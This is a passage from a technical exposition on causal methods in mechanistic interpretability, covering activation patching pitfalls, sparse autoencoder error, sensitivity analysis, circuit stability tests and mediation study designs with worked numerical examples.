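Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, like the effects of 2 and −2 in the small network. They consider this unlikely because DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what this MLP learned.

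Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure the effect of patching each learned direction against the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, instead of asking whether the direction's effect is an illusion. The whole-state patch involves no training. When a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, as 2 and −2 add up to 0 above. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect on the output.

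Distributed alignment search (DAS) often patches a direction that is not the variable in the claim. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model is certain of the target answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the total effect, the learned effect fell close to the total effect across fourteen models. At earlier layers, the usual objective also found directions that changed the answer, mostly by shifting attention, even where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

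Liu and Chen show that this kind of training readily finds a hidden pathway when one exists. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, 81–100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through those pathways. To look for natural examples, they barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the directions in which activations vary most. In the unmodified Pythia-6.9B, with only one of those high-variance directions barred, none of 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement relied on them. Liu and Chen describe these 49 as candidate examples because nobody knows the true mechanism.

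Both sides thus accept that a direction can change the output when patching the whole component does not. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure", while Tanyel and Ayvaz regard the label as a matter of interpretation. A negligible effect from patching the whole component is good evidence that the model does not use the direction on ordinary prompts, unless someone can show that two real signals cancel. The direction may still be useful for controlling the model.

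### What a feature dictionary leaves out

Many researchers patch sparse autoencoder features instead of directions trained for one task. The reconstruction error is the part of an activation that these features fail to reconstruct. If a claim is about a concept, this error may contain part of the model's representation of that concept.

Suppose U measures how negative a review is, 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The dictionary contains a feature F that researchers have labelled "negative review", but it misses another part of the representation, E:

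F = U, E = U

Y = F + 2E

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Patch F and leave E alone | 1 |
| Patch the whole activation | 3 |
| Compare recorded values of F and Y | 3 |

The patch gives the correct effect of the feature, 1, but a researcher who takes F to be the model's whole representation of negativity would underestimate the concept's effect by two thirds. A simplified model that contains only F and Y leads to an overestimate instead. U influences Y through both F and E, but the simplified model leaves out the route through E. The result is unobserved confounding, which makes the feature's effect look three times its true size in recordings. Every part of the network could be observed, but the confounder became unobserved when the researchers described the network with an incomplete set of variables.

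Attribution graphs trace how features lead to an output on a particular prompt, and they represent this error with nodes for what the features fail to explain. These error nodes have arrows to later nodes but none from earlier ones. If an earlier feature G sets the value of U, raising G by 1 raises the output by 3, but the graph would show an effect of 1 through F and attribute the other 2 to an error node with no cause. Including the error makes the sum correct for this prompt, but does not show how the error would change if someone intervened on G.

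The errors are large enough to matter. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced a model's MLPs with learned features and left out the error, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. Much of the error therefore depends systematically on the same activation as the features do, as we would expect if the activation were a common cause of both.

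A larger dictionary captures more information but also changes the units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others could replace similar existing features. Leask and colleagues also split features into simpler ones, such as an Einstein feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An indirect effect for "the Einstein feature" therefore depends on which dictionary defines it. In the example above, a dictionary that added E would reveal the missing route, but researchers would still have to patch F and E separately, because the two are equal on every prompt and recordings couldn't separate their effects.

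### Choosing the variables takes judgement

Pearl's formulas and activation patching both start from a given list of variables, and neither can be used to check whether the list is a good one. Epidemiologists face this problem with treatments such as "obesity". People can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, with different effects on their health, so the effect of obesity on mortality has no single value until somebody specifies how the weight is lost. "This head makes the model truthful" is similarly vague. A researcher has to decide what counts as truthful and which pairs of prompts differ only in truthfulness, then read examples to check that the head's values match the intended meaning.

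Automatic methods move this judgement to another stage. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that are as nearly independent as possible, without training for a large effect. This should guard against the kind of direction Makelov and colleagues describe. In their small network, the projections on (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) always match on natural inputs, so a method based on independence would not separate them. But researchers still had to choose independence as the criterion and decide which text to analyse, and the paper checks its subspaces partly by inspecting them.

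If the map between a network and an explanation is unrestricted, a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that a flexible enough nonlinear map can align almost any network with any algorithm. Researchers usually use only linear maps, which relies on a reasonable but unproven assumption about how networks store information.

Even the boundaries between components are a choice. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of their small network makes the illusory direction look like the correct one. They defend treating attention heads and MLPs as separate units because earlier research found that the two do different kinds of work. Such evidence can support one choice of variables over another, and a good choice should also predict what happens on new prompts. These are empirical arguments about usefulness and are not part of any identification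 formula.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known case of an effect that failed to support the wider claim concerns factual knowledge. In 2022, Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing, a form of denoising, to prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They added noise to the subject's name, restored clean activations at one place at a time, and looked for places where this recovered the right answer. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers had large effects. They took this as evidence that those layers store facts, and designed an editing method, ROME, that changes one MLP's output matrix to make the model give a new answer.

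If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this and found almost no relation between a layer's tracing effect for a fact and the success of editing the fact there. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did. The editing method ROME often worked in layers where tracing indicated the fact was not stored.

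Makelov and colleagues explain this by comparing a ROME edit, which adds a simple term to the output matrix, with an intervention along a single direction. In a range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers, the two have closely similar effects. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, almost all of the effect on the new answer disappeared. An edit can therefore succeed by writing the new answer into the residual stream through a dormant route, even if the layer played no part in producing the old one. This is acceptable for model editing, which is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit should not be treated as evidence of where the fact was stored.

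Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the same possibility, which they have not tested, for edits meant to remove a harmful behaviour. Such an edit might suppress the behaviour by a route the model does not normally use and leave the original route intact.

The tracing effects may have been correct. They show that restoring an activation brings back the answer, but a layer that retrieves a fact and a later layer that only passes it on can have the same indirect effect. Storage is also a property of the weights, and a patch changes only an activation.

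## Sensitivity analysis: how wrong could the attribution be?

Researchers can rarely confirm that an assumption holds exactly, but they can calculate how badly it must fail before a conclusion changes. Statisticians developed the classical sensitivity analysis methods for studies of people, where researchers can record a mediator but not set it. Interpretability researchers are in the same position when they work from recorded activations. When they patch activations instead, the confounding that these methods address is absent, but the result can still depend on the prompts, the replacement value and the sample size.

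### The correlation between the errors

Imai and colleagues designed their method for a randomised treatment and the same linear equations as before, M = αA + ε_M and Y = τA + βM + ε_Y. They call the correlation between the two error terms ρ, which is zero if nothing unobserved influences both mediator and outcome. They calculate the indirect effect for each possible value of ρ instead of assuming that ρ is zero.

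1. Regress M on A. The coefficient is α, and s_M is the standard deviation of what A leaves unexplained in M.
2. Regress Y on A alone, leaving out M. Let s_Y be the standard deviation of what A leaves unexplained in Y.
3. Let r be the correlation between these two unexplained parts.
4. For each value of ρ, calculate

indirect effect = α × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

At ρ = 0 this gives the ordinary regression estimate. The effect is zero only when ρ = r. We can estimate this break-even value from the data, but not ρ itself, which could be anywhere between −1 and 1.

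In the newscast experiment, Imai and colleagues estimated that the public order story's effect through the students' attitude was −0.51, assuming that the NIE and PIE were equal. The estimate stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68, and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero when ρ is above −0.49. Political ideology would probably make ρ positive, so only a trait that pushed attitude and tolerance in opposite directions could explain the result away.

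Converting ρ into shares of variation makes it easier to judge whether such a trait is plausible. If a single confounder produces the correlation, ρ² equals the share of the unexplained variation in M that it accounts for, multiplied by the share it accounts for in Y. A ρ of −0.68 would require a trait that accounted for about 68% of the remaining variation in both attitude and tolerance, or more of one if it accounted for less of the other. *Mediation Analysis with Graph Mediator* (2023) reports a much more fragile result from a study of adolescents' brains. The indirect effect is positive at ρ = 0, but its interval includes zero once ρ reaches −0.05. A confounder that accounted for 5% of the remaining variation in both M and Y would produce a correlation of that size.

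The same calculation works for the toy network with M = A + U + V and Y = 2U, where the component has no effect but a regression on recordings estimates its indirect effect as 1. Here α is 1, s_M is √2, s_Y is 2 and r is about 0.71, so the formula simplifies to 1 − ρ/√(1 − ρ²).

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect of M |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.06 |

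The true ρ is also 0.71, so a researcher who knew it would get the right answer. Without knowing it, they would report that the finding holds unless ρ exceeds 0.71, and might well call it robust because the newscast result has almost the same threshold.

The break-even value always matches the true ρ when a component has no effect, because all the variation in the output among runs with the same A then belongs to ε_Y, which makes the true ρ equal to r. Stronger confounding therefore makes an inactive component's apparent effect look more robust. When V also affects the output, as in Y = 2U + V, the break-even value and the true ρ both rise to 0.95. A high break-even value is reassuring only if there is a separate reason to believe that ρ is smaller. Background knowledge about students can supply such a reason, but in a network whose components and output share most of their upstream causes,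 a large ρ is quite likely.

The method covers only mediator–outcome confounders that the treatment does not change. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (Lindmark, de Luna and Eriksson, 2017) extends it to treatments that are not randomised. It adds a correlation between the errors of the treatment and mediator equations, and another between the errors of the treatment and outcome equations. An analysis of prompts collected from the internet would need this version, because a prompt's topic may influence the treatment, the component and the output.

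### Bounds from two risk ratios

Ding and VanderWeele's method does not need linear equations. It expresses effects as ratios of probabilities, so a ratio of 1 means no effect, and the total effect is the direct effect times the indirect effect. Two numbers describe the strength of an unmeasured confounder U.

- RR_UY compares treated people who have the same mediator value. It is the probability of the outcome at the value of U where the outcome is most likely, divided by the probability where it is least likely.
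- RR_AU compares treated and untreated people who have the same mediator value. It is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common among the treated.

A randomised treatment is unrelated to U in the whole population, but the two can become related among people with the same mediator value. Ding and VanderWeele's example concerns genetic variants on chromosome 15 that may cause lung cancer partly by making people smoke more. Someone who smokes heavily without the variants probably has another reason to smoke, such as stress. Among equally heavy smokers, stress would then be less common in people with the variants. This is called collider bias, and RR_AU measures its strength.

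The two numbers combine into a bounding factor:

BF = (RR_AU × RR_UY) / (RR_AU + RR_UY − 1)

If either number is 1, BF is 1, and the confounder causes no bias. BF is never larger than either number, so a confounder must have both associations to do much damage. Ding and VanderWeele prove that

true direct effect ≥ estimated direct effect / BF

true indirect effect ≤ estimated indirect effect × BF

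In the lung cancer study, the estimated direct effect of the variants was 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.21), and the indirect effect through smoking was 1.03 (0.99 to 1.07). A confounder can reduce the direct effect to 1 only if BF is at least 1.72. This requires the two values that determine BF to both exceed 1.72, and the larger to be at least 1.72 + √(1.72 × 0.72) = 2.83. Meeting both conditions may not be enough. Values of 2 and 3 meet them but give a BF of only 1.5, so the true direct effect is still at least 1.15. The corresponding thresholds for reducing the lower confidence limit to 1 are 1.34 and 2.02.

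These inequalities limit how far confounding could have exaggerated the direct effect or hidden part of the indirect effect. A claim that a component mediates a behaviour requires a limit on the opposite error, an exaggerated indirect effect. Exchanging the labels of the two treatments, and redefining RR_UY and RR_AU accordingly, gives this limit by turning the second inequality into a lower bound on the PIE.

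Researchers often replace the two numbers with one, the E-value, which is how strong both associations would have to be, if they were equal, to explain away the effect. For the lung cancer study it is 2.83. Mediational E-values do the same for direct and indirect effects. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, reports an E-value of 1.92 for the indirect effect of education on women's physical health. A confounder associated with both the mediators and health by a ratio of 1.92 each could explain the whole effect, and ratios of 1.67 could move the confidence interval to include 1.

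The choice of scale affects how robust a result appears. *Application of an analytical framework for multivariate mediation analysis of environmental data* used both approaches to assess the effect of phthalates, chemicals used in plastics, on the length of pregnancy. The E-value was 1.55, which sounds modest. On the variance scale, the confounders' shares of the variation in mediator and outcome would have to multiply to 0.187. If the shares were equal, each would be about 43%, which sounds like a lot.

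### What carries over to networks

No published study appears to have applied ρ, the bounding factor or E-values to a model's internal components. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) instead uses language models to calculate E-values for four observational studies of people.

Patching a component removes the confounding that these methods correct for, because the patch overrides everything that normally determines M. Estimates from recordings can still be confounded, but a network tends to violate the methods' conditions. Both methods assume that the treatment does not change the confounder, whereas changing a transformer's prompt changes almost everything upstream of a component. Ding and VanderWeele's method also requires some overlap in M between clean and corrupted runs. In the toy network, M is −1, 1 or 3 on clean prompts and −2, 0 or 2 on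 corrupted ones, so there is no overlap and RR_AU is undefined. U also completely determines whether the output is 2 or −2, which makes RR_UY infinite. The method therefore gives no bound. The ρ formula gives an answer for the same recordings only because it assumes straight lines between the values that occur.

In a neural network, researchers can often measure the sensitivity parameter instead of guessing it. In a linear system, they can do this in three steps.

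1. Overwrite M with several values and measure how much the output changes per unit. This gives β.
2. Subtract βM from the recorded output of each ordinary run.
3. Among runs with the same A, correlate the remainder with M. This gives ρ.

In the toy network, overwriting M doesn't change the output, so β is 0, the remainder is the output itself, and the correlation is 0.71. But a researcher who has overwritten M already knows the component's effect and no longer needs ρ.

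Measuring the bias is more useful when there are too many components to patch. In a model with 5,120 heads, a researcher could estimate every head's effect from recordings, patch 200 heads chosen at random, and compare the two results for each. If the estimates from recordings often had the wrong sign in the sample, there would be little reason to trust the ranking of the other 4,920 heads. The comparison doesn't assume linearity. The sample has to be random because the heads ranked highest from recordings are likely to include those whose effects confounding has exaggerated most.

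### Varying the patch

An exact patching result still depends on the researcher's choices, and the direction of the patch is one of the easiest to vary. Reporting the NIE, the PIE and the interaction term (INT) together shows how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the run. The effect of name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, for example, depends heavily on the rest of the run. A different corrupted prompt could give values outside the range between the NIE and the PIE, so they are not upper and lower limits.

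Researchers should therefore also vary the corrupted prompt and the replacement value. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how such choices affect circuits made of edges, the connections from one component to another. They scored them with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the outcome. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs.

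They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6. The following results are for EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, when it completes a range of years.

| Replacement value | Method of combining scores across prompts | Edges | Prompts where circuit and model disagree | Jaccard index with first row |
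|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Sum | 28 | 19% | 1 |
| Activation on corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 20% | 0.571 |
| Activation on corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 20% | 0.086 |

The disagreement is smaller than an index of 0.571 seems to show. The index equals 16/28, so the smaller circuit must lie entirely within the larger one. Changing the replacement value affected how many edges were selected but added no new ones. Changing from sum to median had a more serious effect. With an index of 0.086, the third circuit shares only three of its ten edges with the first, although the two match the model about equally often. A researcher who had tried only one of these settings would not have known that the other circuit existed.

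Méloux and colleagues also varied the size of the corruption in GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed as the noise grew, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. A small disturbance and a large one can pass through different components, so a circuit found at one amplitude describes the response to disturbances of that size.

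### Resampling the prompts

An average effect over many prompt pairs can hide large differences between them. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly on the name task and the year task. For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP's gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation added noise to the existing variation.

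The average is still reliable despite variation of this size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 pairs gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But the average is a poor estimate for any single prompt, and the variation can change which edges are included in a circuit when many have scores close to the cut-off. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this analysis, and a circuit usually includes only a small number of them.

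Méloux and colleagues measured this instability with the bootstrap. They resampled the original dataset with replacement to make 100 new ones, and repeated the whole search on each. In a separate test, they generated new datasets from the same templates. The table gives the average share of prompts on which the circuits disagreed with the model, and the average Jaccard index between circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap: disagreement | Bootstrap: Jaccard | New datasets: disagreement | New datasets: Jaccard |
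|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 11% | 0.67 | 3% | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 8% | 1.00 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 66% | 0.39 | 15% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 80% | 0.66 | 77% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 21% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.74 |

Across all models and tasks, the average index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size, so the gap probably comes from another difference between the tests, such as the number of prompts. The jump in disagreement for Llama-3.2-1B on names, from 15% to 66%, also suggests that more than the sampling method changed.

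The Llama results also need caution because a circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts does not explain the model's behaviour. Its instability is therefore weak evidence about the stability of circuits that do. In GPT-2 small, the circuits mostly agreed with the model and were also more stable.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size would have to share almost nine in ten of their edges to reach 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task they report bootstrap results for, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes. The threshold may be too strict when components are redundant, because two heads that do the same job can replace each other from sample to sample without the mechanism changing. Reporting how often each edge appears would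 help distinguish a stable core from interchangeable parts. In the 330 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the year task under varied settings, 464 edges appeared at least once. The most common edge, from the layer 10 MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

### Comparing with randomised networks

Resampling shows whether a method gives the same answer repeatedly, but a method can repeatedly find structure that training did not create. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same analysis to networks with the same architecture and random weights. If B random networks are analysed and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

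p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so even a small number can be enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applied this test to probes, with 100 randomised networks in each experiment. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes of the randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers were clearly better than the randomised ones, which is good evidence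 that training had added spatial information.

When the method is patching, a non-zero indirect effect in a randomised network is not a false positive, because the network's heads really do affect its output. Comparing the trained network with a randomised one can instead show whether a pattern of effects, such as a few heads carrying most of the total, is stronger than the architecture alone would produce. This comparison is especially useful when a method searches for the best component or direction, because a search can find a strong effect by chance. Makelov and colleagues, for example, found a stronger direction after randomising an MLP's weights.

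Complete randomisation is an easy standard to beat because a model with random weights cannot do the task at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, or using a partly trained version of the model. Randomising one block, for example, tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. Some of these controls need no more than an extra pass through the network.

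### Intervals that allow repeated looking

Researchers often check their results while an experiment is running and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a number of prompts chosen in advance. If researchers check it repeatedly, the chance that it excludes the true value at least once rises well above 5%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies intervals that remain valid however often researchers look. Its score for patching is the share of the clean behaviour that denoising recovers:

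recovery = (patched outcome − corrupted outcome) / (clean outcome − corrupted outcome)

The paper sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. For scores in this range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of samples and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 2,000 samples and a δ of 5%, the margin is 0.030. Dividing the 5% among all possible stopping points keeps the total chance of error within 5% even if the results are checked repeatedly, but widens the margin to 0.070.

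A method based on betting gives a much narrower interval when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, a hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the true average is m. Before each new score, the gambler uses the earlier scores to choose a stake, then wins or loses in proportion to how far the new score is from m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every m for which the gambler has not yet reached £20. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this gave a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 samples.

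| Heads restored | Average recovery | Samples to establish at least 0.90: Hoeffding | Samples to establish at least 0.90: betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |

The three heads in the first row are name movers. Denoising a name mover inserts the answer that other heads helped it find, so the high recovery of these heads does not show that the model needs only three heads. The cut-off at 1 lowers the average by hiding overshoot if the patch exceeds the clean behaviour on any prompts, while the cut-off at 0 raises it if any patches make the outcome worse. The interval gives a precise estimate of this score on these prompts. The paper says that it addresses estimation, not identification.

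Researchers who test many components and report the best one need a further correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of components tested. By Hoeffding's formula, testing 144 heads instead of one makes each interval only about 53% wider, and testing 32,491 edges makes it about twice as wide.

An interval does not correct for an unrepresentative set of interventions. In another experiment, the paper simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. It then swapped values between two images in both networks and checked whether the two networks' predictions still agreed. The best simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of cases when each unit was swapped 10% of the time, but in 68.9% when each unit was swapped half the time. Reporting only the milder test would give a narrow interval and a misleadingly high score.

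### Stating the assumptions

Readers can use these checks only if they know which assumption each one tests. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers usually leave this unclear. In their larger audit, two people coded 30 papers without reading the main text, and neither found a section on identification assumptions in any of them.

The audit also counted papers that treat a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as if it established a causal claim. It found 19 of the 30 under a strict rule for settling disagreements between coders, and 26 under a permissive one. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When another person later recoded the papers, their labels matched the settled ones barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa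 of 0.08. The audit therefore supports only the modest conclusion that assumptions are seldom prominent in these papers' abstracts. It does not show how often the main text discusses them.

Lin and Liu propose five requirements for papers that make causal claims. The right-hand column applies them to the claim that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small carries the correct name to the output.

| Requirement | Example |
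|---|---|
| Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal | The claim is causal |
| Name the strategy that identifies the effect | Replacing the head's output with its value on another prompt |
| List the assumptions, with reasons and evidence | The prompts differ only in which name is correct |
| Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it | Three unrelated names also remove the repetition, so repeat the test with the two names swapped |
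| Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails | If the effect shrinks after the swap, part of it came from the repetition |

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: that the chosen components account for all the causal paths, that patching does not activate dormant paths, and that the outcome measures the behaviour of interest. These assumptions matter for the claim that a circuit explains how the model performs a task, but not for measuring the change in output that a patch produces. A paper should therefore state whether it is claiming to explain the task or only reporting the effect of a patch.

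Some critics see interpretability as engineering, and Lin and Liu reply that a paper can avoid the requirements by not using causal language. Others think formal disclosure is premature, and Lin and Liu reply that their proposal does not impose any particular theory of causation. They accept that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Researchers can easily copy a standard sentence about assumptions from another paper, but they have to run the experiment again to report a second set of effects from a different corrupted prompt.

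## Designs that need weaker assumptions

Researchers can change the experiment, the quantity they estimate or the network itself so that the conclusion rests on weaker assumptions, whereas sensitivity analysis leaves the study as it is. The crossover design weakens the assumptions by using each unit twice. There are several other options, each with its own drawbacks.

| Design | What changes | What researchers no longer need | Price |
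|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | A second group gets randomly chosen mediator values | No mediator–outcome confounding | No interaction, in any unit |
| Encouragement | Researchers nudge the mediator | Full control of the mediator | The nudge must have no other route to the outcome |
| Path patching | Researchers patch one connection, not a whole component | A component with only one route to the output | Many more runs, and interactions remain |
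| Interventional effects | A random draw sets the mediator | Cross-world independence | The effect can be non-zero when nothing is mediated in any unit |
| Bottleneck | Everything passes through the mediator | No mediator–outcome confounding | A different model, often a less accurate one |

### Randomising the mediator in a second group

In their 2013 paper on experimental designs, Imai and colleagues describe the parallel design, in which researchers randomly split participants into two groups. In one group they randomise only the treatment, then record the mediator and the outcome. In the other they randomise both the treatment and the mediator, then record the outcome. No unobserved trait can influence a mediator value that the researchers chose at random, so they don't have to assume there is no mediator–outcome confounding. They still have to assume that consistency holds for each participant,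 not just on average.

One possible application is a study in which Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region of the prefrontal cortex while people responded to offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. The treatment is whether the offer is fair or unfair, the mediator is activity in that region, and the outcome is whether the person rejects the offer. All the participants wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was stimulating them, which makes consistency more plausible.

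Even with both groups, the indirect effect is out of reach, because researchers still never see M(a') and Y(a, m) in the same participant. Imai and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that treatment and mediator do not interact:

Y(a, m) − Y(a, m') = Y(a', m) − Y(a', m')

for every unit and every pair of mediator values. The direct effect is then the same at every value of the mediator, and subtraction gives

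indirect effect = total effect − average of [Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)]

The equality must hold in each unit. The following example, adapted from theirs, has two equally common kinds of prompt pair.

| Prompt pair | M(a) | M(a') | Y(a, 1) | Y(a, 0) | Y(a', 1) | Y(a', 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second kind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the last four columns averages 0.5, so there is no interaction on average. The total effect is 0 because the outcome is 1 on every unpatched run, and the average direct effect is also 0, so the parallel design estimates an indirect effect of 0. But patching M(a') into the clean run lowers the outcome from 1 to 0 on every pair, so the NIE is 1.

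Researchers can check only the average version of the assumption. It looks doubtful for the ultimatum game, where disrupting the region affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones. Without the assumption, the parallel design gives a range for the indirect effect. When the mediator and outcome are binary, this range is never wider than the one from randomising the treatment alone and sometimes excludes zero, but it tends to be wide.

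Interpretability researchers do something similar when they hold a head at zero on both prompts and measure how much the difference between the outcomes shrinks. Statisticians call this reduction the portion eliminated. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that it can be non-zero even when the treatment has no effect on the mediator. Suppose the outcome is A × M, where A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and M is the head's output, which is 1 on both. Holding the head at zero removes the whole difference in outcome, but patching gives an indirect effect of 0 because the head's output is the same on both prompts. The ablation has detected that the effect through paths bypassing the head depends on the head's output, which is an interaction rather than mediation.

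### Nudging the mediator

Researchers often cannot set a mediator such as anxiety to a chosen value, but they can raise or lower it. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a news story about immigration affected people's opinions, perhaps by making them anxious. In an encouragement design, the researchers would randomise the story and also ask a random subset of participants to write about an event that had made them anxious.

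This design uses the logic of instrumental variables. Suppose the writing task raises anxiety by κ, and each unit of anxiety changes the opinion by β. The task then changes the opinion by κβ, and dividing by κ gives β. An unobserved trait that influences both anxiety and opinion does not bias this ratio, because the writing task was assigned at random. The trait would bias a direct comparison of people with different anxiety levels.

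The design requires that the nudge affect the outcome only through the mediator, a condition called the exclusion restriction. This condition fails if participants take the task as a hint that the researchers are interested in the bad side of immigration. The design also requires monotonicity, meaning the nudge moves nobody's mediator in the wrong direction. This could fail too, since writing about an anxious moment may calm some people.

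The design estimates effects only for people who respond to the nudge. In a population that Imai and colleagues simulated based on the immigration experiment, the NIE was 0.301 for everyone and 0.392 for responders, while the PIE changed sign, from −0.045 for everyone to 0.014 for responders. With a yes-or-no mediator and outcome, the parallel version of the design gives only a range for the responders' effects. A crossover version gives a single value for people the nudge can influence, but only if there is no carryover between periods.

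In a network, the nudge would be a change to something upstream of the head, such as an earlier activation. This has one attraction over patching. The head computes its own new value, so it is less likely to end up with one it could never produce. But the residual stream threatens the exclusion restriction, because other components can read whatever reaches the head. Take the earlier network in which M has no effect:

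M = A + U + V

Y = 2U + cV

Raising V by 1 raises M by 1 and Y by c, so the instrumental estimate of M's effect on Y is c. M's true effect here is 0, so the estimate is correct only if c is 0. The error grows when the nudge has a weaker effect on M. If M contained 0.1V instead of V, the estimate would be 10c. In general, the estimate equals β + γ/κ, where β is M's effect on the outcome, κ is the nudge's effect on M, and γ is the nudge's effect on the outcome by all other routes. When κ is small, even a small γ can cause a large error.

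### Patching one connection

A researcher who can edit activations can enforce the exclusion restriction by letting the change reach only the component under study. Path patching does this by intervening on an edge, the connection from a sender to a receiver, instead of on a node. It is possible in a transformer because each component's input is a sum. If x is the receiver's input on the clean prompt, before rescaling, Lieberum and colleagues replace it with

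x − sender's clean output + sender's corrupted output

and leave the stream unchanged for everything else.

Suppose component A feeds B both directly and through C. A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and

C = A

B = A + 2C + 4AC

| Patched into the clean run | A as B receives it | C | B | Fall in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| The node A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
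| The edge A → B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| The edge A → C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Patching the edge A → B excludes the effect through C, because C still receives the clean value. Without the term 4AC, the two edges would have effects of 1 and 2, which add up to the node's effect of 3. With the term, the edges' effects add up to 11, but the node's effect is only 7. Restoring one edge at a time in the corrupted run gives effects of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, while restoring the node gives 7. Path patching therefore separates the two routes but does not isolate the interaction between them.

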